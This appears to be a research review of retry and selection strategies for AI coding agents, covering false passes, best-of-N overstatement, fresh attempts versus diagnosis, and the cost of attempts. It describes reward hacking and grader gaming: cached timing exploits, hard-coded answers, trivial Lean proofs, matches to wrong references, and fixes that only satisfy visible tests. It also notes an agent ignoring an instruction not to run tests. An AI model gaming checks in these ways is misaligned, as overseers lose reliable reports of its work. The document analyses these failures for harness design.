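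Newer models still produce false passes on other tasks. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines code that models repaired after a software library changed its interface. A test with a typical input accepted 71% of the wrong programs by GPT-5.6-luna. Adding an edge-case input lowered this to 48% without rejecting any correct program. The expanded test accepted only 11% of the wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b. These percentages are rough because the samples are small (23 wrong programs from GPT-5.6-luna and 43 from gpt-oss-20b).

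A newer model's mistakes can be harder for tests to catch even if a smaller share of its accepted work is wrong. For example, if a weak model is correct 40% of the time and 10% of its wrong solutions pass the tests, about 13% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If a newer, stronger model is correct 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong solutions pass, only about 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes.

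*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a related pattern in models during training. As the models improved, false passes became a smaller share of rewarded solutions, mainly because correct solutions became more common. The rate at which the models produced false passes did not clearly fall late in training.

Neither of these newer experiments varied the number of attempts per task, so the evidence for an optimum of five or fewer attempts still comes from short Python problems and models from 2024 or earlier. A firm shouldn't adopt that optimum as a rule for current agents, although the method for finding it would work just as well with them.

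### Accepted answers in mathematics

Rao and colleagues directly tested whether responses that pass only after several attempts deserve less trust. They had Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, answer each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass, and checked a random sample of accepted responses from each group. The table shows the share that each checker judged wrong.

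| Attempts needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The human experts were three mathematicians with doctorates, who read 100 responses per group without knowing which group a response came from. The two language models judged 1,000 per group. Like the experts, both models found more false passes in the later groups, but only about a quarter to a half as many as the experts found. A harness that relied on one of these models would correctly rank the risk of early and late passes but badly underestimate its size.

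With 100 responses per group, each figure from the experts has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. The difference between the first and last groups is too large to be chance, but the difference between the first and middle groups could be chance. Only one expert read each response, so nobody knows how often the experts would have disagreed.

The first group also includes only problems with one accepted and one rejected response among the first two, so it doesn't represent easy problems in general. It excludes every problem on which both responses passed, where false passes are probably rarer. The 28% is therefore likely too high for first-attempt passes overall.

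The responses counted as false reached the right number through invalid steps, and they passed because the program compared only final answers. One problem asked for 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. The correct value is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. One accepted response drifted into strings of unrelated words before giving 2.414. The equivalent in software would be a fix that works although the agent misunderstood the bug, which is less serious than a fix that doesn't work. The percentages therefore don't carry over to code, though the upward trend may.

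A smaller check by Brown and colleagues found much lower rates of false passes. They read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had matched the reference answer on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In 96 of them, both the reasoning and the reference were valid. False passes were again concentrated on hard problems. On problems where the model matched the reference in at most 10% of its attempts, 4 of 15 solutions were false passes, compared with 5 of 90 on the rest.

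Three of those four came from one problem with a wrong reference answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes matched that answer by making a mistake of its own. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct received no credit for the problem because it never matched the wrong answer in 10,000 attempts.

Rao and colleagues created the same situation on purpose. They replaced the reference answers to 20% of their training problems with "0" and let Llama 3.1 8B make either 2 or 16 attempts per problem. With 2 attempts, the model produced a response that matched the false reference on 4.3% of the corrupted problems. With 16, it did so on 28.1%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of a match, the first figure would imply 29.6% for 16 attempts, so repetition alone accounts for the increase. (The comparison is approximate, because the two settings also trained the model differently.)

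### Simulated grading errors

Meir and colleagues took recorded answers from Llama 3.1 8B and simulated graders that made random mistakes at fixed rates. Under their policy, the model made one attempt per round at every open question. The budget averaged three attempts per question on GSM8K and five on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The table shows how many questions ended with a correct accepted answer.

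| Grader | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Accepts 2% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones | 97.3% | 83.5% |
| Accepts 8% of wrong answers, rejects 15% of correct ones | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| Accepts 25% of wrong answers, rejects 5% of correct ones | 90.3% | 63.1% |

The grader's errors did more harm on MMLU-Pro, the harder question set, than on GSM8K. The model answered 81% of the GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, so the grader had few wrong answers to accept. On MMLU-Pro it answered 47% correctly, and each further round gave the grader another chance to accept a mistake. With the least accurate grader, the result on MMLU-Pro was the same after three attempts per question as after five, because by the third attempt practically every question had an accepted answer and there was almost nothing left to retry. About 37% of those accepted answers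 were wrong.

False passes even improved one result. When the model retried each question until an answer passed, with a budget averaging one attempt per question, it answered 10.4% of MMLU-Pro correctly with a perfect grader and 29.5% with the least accurate one. The false passes let the model move on from questions that would otherwise have used up the budget.

Real graders don't make mistakes at random. A test suite that misses an edge case accepts the same wrong solution every time, and test quality varied widely across the problems in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment. The simulation therefore shows how the damage grows with the error rate, but not how much damage to expect on a particular project.

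### Why the top score is too high

Some graders return a number instead of a pass or fail, such as a program's running time or a reward model's rating of an answer. In best-of-N, the winning score usually overstates the attempt's quality, because the best score is often partly due to luck.

Suppose an agent writes many versions of a program to make it faster, but every version really takes 100 milliseconds. Each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. The best recorded time will improve as the agent writes more versions, even though none of them is faster. The fastest of 10 versions will appear to take about 92 milliseconds, the fastest of 100 about 87, and the fastest of 1,000 about 84.

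*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of this error when real differences and measurement errors both follow a bell curve:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. In the timing example h² is zero, so the winner's whole lead over the average version comes from noise. If h² were 0.5, half of that lead would be real.

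Selection causes problems even when the harness tests one candidate at a time, if it keeps every change that seems to help. With the same timing error as before, a change that makes the program 5 milliseconds slower will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, it will appear to make the program about 2.6 milliseconds faster on average.

Timing the winner a second time, independently, gives an unbiased estimate of its speed if the errors are random. It doesn't correct for an exploit, which can produce the same false score every time. For example, a version could store its result during a warm-up run and return it instantly when the clock starts. It would then beat every version that does the computation while being timed. If one version in 1,000 does this, the chance that a batch contains at least one is 1% for 10 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

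This is more dangerous than the equivalent with pass-or-fail tests, where an agent that stops at its first pass usually finds an honest solution to an easy task before it finds an exploit. Best-of-N selects from the whole batch and picks the exploit even if the batch contains hundreds of good solutions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this risk has a limit, because every result comes from the model's ordinary output. Selection can find an exploit that the model already produces occasionally, but it can't create a new one.

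### When more candidates make the result worse

As the number of samples N grows, the top grader score never falls, but the true quality of the selected answer can rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

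*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the effect of adding one more candidate depends mostly on answers near the top 1/N of the scores, because those are the ones competing for first place. With 10 candidates, the grader's accuracy matters most around the 90th percentile, and with 1,000, around the 99.9th. A reward model can rank ordinary answers reliably but be wrong about the rare ones with extreme scores, which its training data may hardly cover. In that case, best-of-N helps until N is large enough to reach those rare answers.

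Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial case in which they knew where the grader went wrong. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and gave each a true score. The grader's scores matched the true ones except at the very top, where a higher score meant a worse response. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, ordinary best-of-N did worse than soft best-of-N, a more cautious method that picks at random among the candidates but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. With about 50 candidates, soft best-of-N achieved a true score about 10% higher.

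The experiments also included graders with less predictable faults. For 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the "true" scores, and much smaller reward models selected the responses. Some of the small graders were trained on data in which a quarter of the comparisons were wrong. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell. In others, the grader was misleading from the start, and picking a response at random would have worked better.

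The single turning point makes the best N fairly easy to find, and Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for it. However, the algorithm needs true scores for a sample of responses, so someone has to grade that sample carefully first. The experiments used small, old Pythia models and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. They confirm that the rise and fall happens, but they don't show at what N the fall would begin for a current coding agent.

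*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N comes close to the highest possible win rate, although other methods can achieve higher average quality. Win rate measures how often the selected answer beats an answer from another source. It ignores margins, so a method can win most comparisons narrowly and lose a few by a lot. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but in software a few very bad results can outweigh many slightly better ones.

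### Distrusting unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to correct the scores instead of limiting N. They assume that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike its usual inputs. To detect such answers, they train a second network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network predicts accurately only on familiar responses, so they subtract its prediction error from the score as a penalty.

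They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K questions, so the other two sets show how well the method transfers. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains many kinds of reasoning puzzles. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
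|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

When candidates were selected by score alone, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was nine tenths lower with 512 candidates than with the best N. Adding the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of the decline on BIG-Bench Hard.

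The bottom row, however, shows that the best policy on both unfamiliar sets was to ignore the reward model's score and choose the least unusual answer. Most of the benefit there seems to come from avoiding strange responses, which suggests that the reward model's score added little on unfamiliar data. But preferring typical answers can fail on hard problems, where people most want extra attempts, because the typical answer may be wrong and the correct one rare.

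The method could reduce accidental errors in a model's ratings of code, but it offers little protection against an exploit that looks like ordinary work. For example, a function with a hard-coded answer may be short, tidy and typical.

### Proof checkers

Retries are safest with a proof checker, because every proof it accepts is correct. Stroebl and colleagues call this kind of grader an "oracle". Lean, a language for writing formal theorems and proofs, has such a checker. If the checker rejects a valid proof, for example because it times out, the model can produce another.

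Brown and colleagues tested 130 such problems, all Lean versions of problems from the MATH set. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of them than GPT-4o did with one attempt each. On MATH problems in ordinary language, the same model had gained almost nothing from its last 9,900 attempts, because neither voting nor a reward model could identify the rare correct answers. In Lean, one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough, because the checker will identify it. But the model has to write a complete formal proof, which can be much harder than giving a numerical answer.

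A proof checker's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. In ordinary arithmetic no natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n, but Lean will accept a one-line proof that one exists, using n = 0. A mistake like this in a long statement can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Repeated attempts make the model more likely to find the trivial proof, which the checker will always accept.

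The harness must also close simpler loopholes by stopping the model from editing the statement or adding its own assumptions, and by rejecting proofs that contain "sorry", the word Lean uses to mark a missing step.

Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into Lean so that more tasks can have a reliable grader. This would move the risk of error from the proof to the translation. A person would still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but only once, before the first attempt, however many attempts follow.

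## Experiments comparing fresh attempts with diagnosis

When an attempt fails, an agent can start again from the original task or use the failure to work out what went wrong. Many coding tools take the second approach, showing the model its failed program and the test output, then asking for a correction. Developers often compare this approach with a single attempt, which overstates the benefit of diagnosis because a fresh second attempt would also have solved some of the tasks.

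Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much of the benefit comes from the extra attempts. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models tried the 378 Python problems in MBPP+, then made up to eight retries at each problem they had failed. The table shows the share of problems solved in the end. (Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

| Retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
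|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only (fresh attempt) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Task, failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Task, failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempts. Retries with test output seemed to add 12 points, but fresh attempts added 18 and used half as many output tokens. Replacing the test output with a bare statement that the program was wrong made no measurable difference to the retries' success rate.

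Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. Models given their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced the copying. At 7B, diagnosis also scored highest in the table, but its lead over fresh attempts was within the margin of error, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens. Anchoring did the most harm to models with poor first attempts and almost none at 7B, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger models in current agents.

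### Editing only the suspected fault

In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) used larger models and gave them more specific help. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B each wrote one program per problem for three sets of Python problems. Of these programs, 488 failed the full tests, which include hidden ones.

To find the likely fault in a program, Jha recorded which lines each test ran. A standard formula, called Ochiai, gives a line a high score if failing tests run it and passing tests don't:

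suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))

F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line.

The leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by four might have one line that checks the divisibility, one that returns "yes" and one that returns "no". If the tests try 1900, 2023 and 2024, only 1900 fails. The "yes" line runs for 1900 and 2024, so it scores 1/√2, or 0.71. The check runs for all three years and scores 1/√3, or 0.58. The "no" line scores zero. The "yes" line therefore ranks first, although the mistake is in the check just above it.

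Without the test on 1900, no test fails, and the formula needs a failing test to locate the fault. Of the 488 programs, 212 passed every visible test. The visible tests narrowed the suspect lines to a small enough group in only 44 cases (9.0%). To get a larger sample, Jha also used hidden tests to locate faults, which worked in 177 cases. A deployed agent has no hidden tests, so this part of the experiment gives the agent better information than it would have in practice.

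For each of these programs, the model made 16 attempts of each of three kinds:

- **Fresh attempt:** the model saw only the original task and wrote a whole new program.
- **Edit at the suspected fault:** the model saw the failed program with the suspect lines removed and filled the gap.
- **Edit elsewhere:** the model filled a gap of the same length in another part of the program.

The edits elsewhere were a control, in case small edits help wherever they are.

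A case counted as solved if any of the 16 attempts passed all the tests. Fresh attempts solved 40 cases that edits at the suspected fault did not, those edits solved 3 that fresh attempts did not, and both solved another 9. Neither solved 124, and the last of the 177 cases had no fresh attempts. Edits at the suspected fault beat edits elsewhere by 11 cases to 1, so the location probably contained some useful information, though the advantage was not statistically significant for any single model.

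The result varied by model. Fresh attempts won 19 to 1 with each Qwen model but only 2 to 1 with Gemma. In a later replication with Mistral-Small-24B, they won 25 to 0. In the 44 cases that visible tests could locate, fresh attempts won 10 to 2, which is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The clear advantage of fresh attempts therefore depends on cases that an ordinary agent couldn't have located.

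### Cheap edits that repeat themselves

Comparing equal numbers of attempts puts edits at a disadvantage because they are much shorter. An edit averaged 21.7 output tokens and a fresh attempt 371.1, so 16 edits used slightly fewer output tokens than one fresh attempt. But the 16 edits together solved only 6.8% of the cases, while one fresh attempt solved 10.1% and 16 solved 27.8%. Edits solved more cases only when the output token budget was too small for one fresh attempt. Counting input tokens would make the edits compare less favorably, since each edit prompt contains the whole program.

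The edits did badly partly because they were so alike. In 48.9% of edits, the model put back exactly the lines that Jha had removed. It had written the surrounding code to fit those faulty lines, which made them the most natural way to fill the gap. On average, 16 edits at the suspected fault produced about 4 different programs, while 16 fresh attempts produced about 13.

Repetition doesn't explain the whole difference. Among attempts that changed the program, 8.5% of the edits and 11.3% of the fresh attempts succeeded. Jha also widened the typical gap from one line to five, which cut exact repeats to under 5%, but the wider edits still did worse than fresh attempts.

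### Remembering a failure in a real project

An agent can easily rewrite everything when the task is a single function, but in a real project it first has to find the relevant code. A record of an earlier failure might save it some of that work. Ye and colleagues tested this on their 75 Python bugs. The small model, gpt-5.4-mini, made six first attempts at each bug, and 181 of these attempts failed. They then ran five retries for each failure, all from the original files. One was a plain retry, and the other four added some record of the failure to the prompt.

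| Added to the prompt | Passed the bug's tests | Of these, failed other tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Shortened transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Extract of failing tests and error messages | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and extract | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Every record raised the pass rate on the bug's own tests, by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a small drop to a gain of about 19 points. A smaller sample could easily have been misleading. In an interim analysis of the first 46 bugs, the pass rate with the transcript was 18.6 points higher than with a plain retry, a significant difference, but on the other 29 bugs it was 5.9 points lower.

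When agents had seen the earlier test output, between 14% and 22% of their successful retries failed other tests in the project, compared with about 5% for plain retries and for retries with only a lesson. Agents that see the output may be more inclined to make changes that satisfy the visible tests. However, the researchers added this check after seeing the main results, and the pattern weakened but didn't disappear when they left out the tests of formatting and timing.

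A retry cost 2.1 cents with nothing added, 2.5 cents with the transcript and 3.0 cents with the lesson, including the cost of writing it. Dividing by the share of retries that passed both sets of tests gives 7.4, 7.6 and 8.4 cents per successful repair. On these figures, an employer has no financial reason to prefer one kind of retry over another.

The clearest change was that agents with a transcript of the earlier attempt more often tried something. In 31% of plain retries, the agent never edited a Python file, sometimes because it declared the task done at once. With the transcript, that fell to 14%. A follow-up experiment tested whether just telling the agent that it had failed would work as well. With gpt-5.4-mini, the repair success rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with the failure notice, the only significant result among twelve comparisons. The agent seems to benefit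 from the details of what it tried, as well as from knowing that it failed.

Retries rarely had trouble finding the right file. With every prompt, at least 94% of the retries that made any edits changed a file that the real fix also changes. When a lesson listed such a file first, the retry succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% when it didn't. The larger gpt-5.4 showed similar gains from the transcript and the lesson, but those results were even less certain because they came from only 85 failures.

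### What to keep, and when to start again

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes FailFast–RestartSmart, the system whose retries did better when they kept old code edits than when they started from nothing. Its designers left out written summaries of the failed attempt because they had noticed that long ones made the new attempt stick to the old reasoning. The agent received the old edits without explanation and could use or discard them. This only partly fits Verma's account of anchoring, since an agent could also anchor on the old code.

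Fresh attempts are also much less useful if the harness has to abandon an unfinished attempt to start one. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. At 20,000 tokens, a program predicted which attempts would succeed, and the harness restarted the less promising half. For an agent running Qwen3-Coder, this lowered the share of tasks solved from 46.2% to 41.5%. Letting attempts continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, limit and stopping rule.

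The restarts failed because the predictor was good only at recognising hard tasks. After 20,000 tokens, it did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The harness therefore discarded partial attempts that were as likely to lead to a solution as their replacements.

### Repair without running the code

Most agents learn that a fix is wrong by running the program. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without that ability in *To Run or Not to Run*. They gave Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) 100 tasks each from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the agents could run anything, while in another, the prompt told them not to run tests or project scripts, and the software the project needed was missing. They could still search, read and edit files.

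| Agent and tasks | Solved without running code | Solved with running code | Tokens saved by not running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |

On average, the ban lowered success by 1.25 points, which is well within chance. With 100 tasks per row, the experiment could have missed a real loss of several points. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, so the researchers ran the Verified tasks again with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then solved 63%, four points fewer than when it could use the commands freely.

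Running the code did little to help the agents find the fault, because they usually found the right file by reading. It also often gave them false reassurance. When an agent failed a task in both conditions and had tested its edits in the unrestricted one, the tests it chose had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. An agent that sees its tests pass has no failure to diagnose, and Jha met the same obstacle in 212 programs.

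Some of the success without running code may come from models having memorized the real fix during training. Lin and colleagues compared each agent's patches across the two conditions and found that 24% of Claude Code's and 1% of Codex's were identical. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but a model could also have memorized the idea of a fix and write it differently each time.

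Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, made a smaller change by prompting agents to write more or fewer test files of their own. Each model worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When the prompt discouraged new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 304 tasks instead of 317 and used 49% fewer input tokens, while DeepSeek v3.2 solved 291 instead of 300 and used 33% fewer. When the prompt encouraged new test files, Gemini 3 Pro solved 366 tasks instead of 371. GPT-5.2 still solved 359, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

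None of these differences was significant. But the results for Kimi are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 points, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that agents do equally well without the tests.

Agents used the test files they wrote partly to see what the program was doing, which is closer to diagnosis than to trial and error. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements in these files that print a value from the running program and 5 that check whether a value is right. Discouraging agents from writing tests removes some diagnosis and some trial and error, so the small effect on success can't be attributed to either one.

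### A case where targeted help won

Jha cites a contrary result from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 536 failures by teams of AI agents working on web tasks. One task was to find supermarkets near Lincoln Park in Chicago that sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. A single targeted intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, while up to three fresh attempts repaired 6.90%.

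The researchers' software had recorded every model response and web result in the failed attempt. A set of rules and a language model searched this record for symptoms such as ignoring an error, repeating an action or disobeying an instruction. The software replayed the recorded responses up to the first step with strong enough evidence of a problem, then told the agent what seemed to be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent then continued freely.

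Replay alone doesn't explain the success. When the software chose a random step and gave only a general instruction to check it, 3.73% of the failures ended in a repair. When it chose the last step, 1.31% did. General reflection repaired fewer failures than fresh attempts did. Agents that saw their old answer and had to consider why it might be wrong repaired 4.29% in up to three full attempts.

Several differences in design could explain why targeted help won here but lost in Jha's experiment. Jha held the code on both sides of a small gap constant, so the model could change only a line or two. Luan and colleagues held constant only what came before the chosen step, so the agent could change everything after it. Their agent also received an explanation in words, while Jha's model saw only the gap, with no reason for it. The tasks also differed. A long web search may contain early steps worth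 keeping, while a short function is easy to rewrite from scratch.

The fresh attempts were probably weaker in the web experiment as well. Luan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, while Jha set it to 0.8. A low temperature tends to reduce the variety that fresh attempts depend on, although results still varied a good deal. When Luan and colleagues reran tasks that had succeeded, 85 of 162 attempts failed. Their prompt also asked for only a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from searching.

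The recorded number of model calls raises a more serious doubt. If every unrepaired case used all three of its fresh attempts, there were at least 1,534 fresh attempts, but the paper lists only 1,021 calls for them. That is less than one call per attempt, for tasks that should take several. The 536 interventions used 1,328 calls. Either the records are incomplete or many fresh attempts ended before the agents had done any real work. A sounder baseline might narrow the gap between fresh attempts and diagnosis.

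One of the successful fresh attempts was also little more than a guess. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the pages the agents had opened didn't contain the data. In the fresh attempt, the agent answered 30%, which matched the reference, but acknowledged that it had relied on general weather patterns. In both kinds of retry with feedback, the agent reported that it couldn't determine the answer, and the grader counted both as failures.

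Feedback may help even when it doesn't describe the failure that occurred. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports that, for programs that control robots, retries with ready-made feedback matched to the type of failure succeeded more often than fresh attempts. But feedback taken from other failures did about as well, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. The feedback may simply have given the model useful guidance that it lacked at the start. Luan and colleagues had no equivalent control, in which the agent would stop at the suspicious step but receive the diagnosis of a different failure.

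### Do fresh attempts win by guessing?

The technique that lost 40 to 3 in Jha's comparison was a narrow one, in which particular models filled a small gap at a place chosen by a formula, so the score does not show that guessing beats understanding. Jha did not ask the models why the program had failed, did not show them the test output, and switched off Qwen3.6's option to reason before answering. In the leap-year example, a programmer who understood the mistake would probably rewrite the divisibility check, which lies outside the gap.

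An agent can come to understand a bug well during a fresh attempt. In Ye and colleagues' plain retries, the agent had no memory of its last attempt, but it could still diagnose the bug by reading the code and running the test. The results without code execution also suggest that agents solve many tasks mainly by reading and reasoning. If so, a second fresh attempt may succeed because the agent reasons better than it did in the first.

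This defence of understanding is weaker for Jha's own fresh attempts, which averaged 371 tokens including the program and so left little room for written reasoning. The experiment mostly compares rewriting a function with patching it, and provides little evidence about careful thought in either approach.

The experiments in which models did write a diagnosis provide better evidence against it. Verma's models did not do significantly better by explaining their failures than by making fresh attempts, and neither did gpt-5.4-mini with its lessons. But these were all small models, and gpt-5.4-mini ran at a low reasoning setting. Ye and colleagues checked whether the lessons named the right files and functions, but not whether the explanations were correct. A wrong explanation could easily be worse than none, so averaging the results of right and wrong explanations may hide a benefit from the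 right ones.

Researchers could separate the difficulty of diagnosis from the difficulty of repair by giving some agents a correct explanation of the failure and giving others the same budget for fresh attempts. A person who knows the fix would write the explanation without revealing it. If the explanation didn't help, the difficulty would lie in writing the repair. If it helped a lot, diagnosis would be worthwhile whenever an agent could produce a correct one often enough without using too much of its budget. The 40 to 3 result and the 20% repair rate can't settle this, because the help in both experiments came from an automatic method that could misidentify the fault.

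## What changes when each attempt costs more

If cheap attempts cause trial and error, making each attempt cost more should lead to more thought beforehand. Psychologists have tested this on people by making puzzle moves slower or more laborious, and programming teachers have tested it by deducting marks for careless submissions. Experiments on AI agents are newer, and in most of them agents respond weakly or not at all to a stated cost.

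### Puzzles with costlier moves

In the eight-puzzle, the player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three frame with one gap until they form the right pattern. In 1998, Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne compared making each move with a single keypress to making it by typing a string of characters. *Paying the price works* (Morgan and Patrick, 2013) reports that people planned more and needed fewer moves when they had to type. They also paused longer between moves, and their comments while thinking aloud showed more planning.

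Typing a string takes both effort and time, so *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999) tested other burdens. In the slide-jump puzzle, only the undo command was made more burdensome. In the eight-puzzle, the computer locked for a while after every move, and a third experiment used the same delay in an office administration task. In all three experiments, the added burden led to more planning and shorter solutions. The undo experiment is the most like an agent's retry, because the burden applied only when people wanted to take back a move.

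In *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, Knowles and Delaney (2005) made mistakes in a puzzle more time-consuming for one group of students than for another. Students had to move three hobbits and three orcs across a river in a boat that holds two, without letting the orcs outnumber the hobbits on either bank. When students in one group broke that rule, they saw a message and carried on. Students in the other group had to watch ten words appear, at three seconds per word, and rate how pleasant each one was.

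In one experiment, 81 students solved the puzzle twice. One group faced the penalty, but only the first time. Over the two solutions, the penalty group averaged 2.35 illegal moves and the other group averaged 6.48. The penalty group's rate stayed low after the penalty ended. In another experiment, the effect carried over to a puzzle with the same structure but a different story.

The number of legal moves didn't change, however. The penalty made people check each move against the rule, but it didn't help them find a shorter route across the river. A penalty for failed tests might likewise teach a programmer to avoid them without improving their understanding of the program.

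Morgan and Patrick made the goal of a puzzle harder to see for some students than for others. They used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each puzzle had four disks and could be solved in 15 moves. Moving a disk was equally easy for all 36 students. One group could always see the target arrangement, a second had to move the mouse to uncover it, and a third also had to wait 2.5 seconds.

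| | Always visible | Mouse movement | Mouse movement and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before first move | 7.7 s | 9.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Moves per puzzle | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Solved in 15 moves | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| Total time per puzzle | 53.3 s | 55.7 s | 49.5 s |

The students who had to wait looked at the target about half as often as those who only had to move the mouse. They seem to have memorised it and planned from memory, and they got better at this over the session. The extra planning didn't make them slower overall. However, Morgan and Patrick cite an earlier study in which the same delay led to more planning without reducing the number of moves, possibly because the target pattern was too hard to remember.

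All of these experiments made something more expensive but left thinking free, whereas a change in token prices affects an agent's reasoning as much as its actions. The closest equivalent to the puzzle experiments would be a charge for each test run or submission, with the price of reading and reasoning unchanged.

### Students and automatic graders

Many programming courses use an automatic grader that scores a student's program within seconds or minutes. Teachers complain that students repeatedly change something, submit it and check the score. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, tried to discourage this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia, where students worked in pairs. Whenever a pair's new submission scored lower than its last, the pair permanently lost half the difference from its final grade.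 A drop from 89 to 87, for example, took one point off the grade. The teachers forgave each pair's worst drop.

| | Without penalty (163 pairs) | With penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Pairs with at least one drop | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

The pairs submitted about half as often and rarely made their programs worse. In a survey, about a third of the students said they had tested their own code more. The median grade hardly changed, but the mean fell by ten points, so some pairs must have done much worse. Twelve groups reported stopping at 90–95% because they didn't want to risk a penalty, and one had waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline.

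When the teachers introduced the penalty in the second semester, they also dropped a 12-hour wait between grade requests, stopped giving marks for test coverage and provided a few basic checks that students could run themselves. The first semester's count also includes code that students uploaded only to share with their partner. The true fall in reliance on the grader may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

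Reducing credit for extra submissions had a similar effect in a computer architecture course at the University of Illinois. *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up* (Butler and Herman, 2023) compared two semesters. In one, students could make a full-credit submission every 12 hours. In the other, they had two full-credit submissions, and each later one earned less credit. Under the second policy, the share of correct first submissions rose significantly on 7 of 16 assignment parts, six of which were the harder second parts. The largest rise was from 44.8% to 68.4%.

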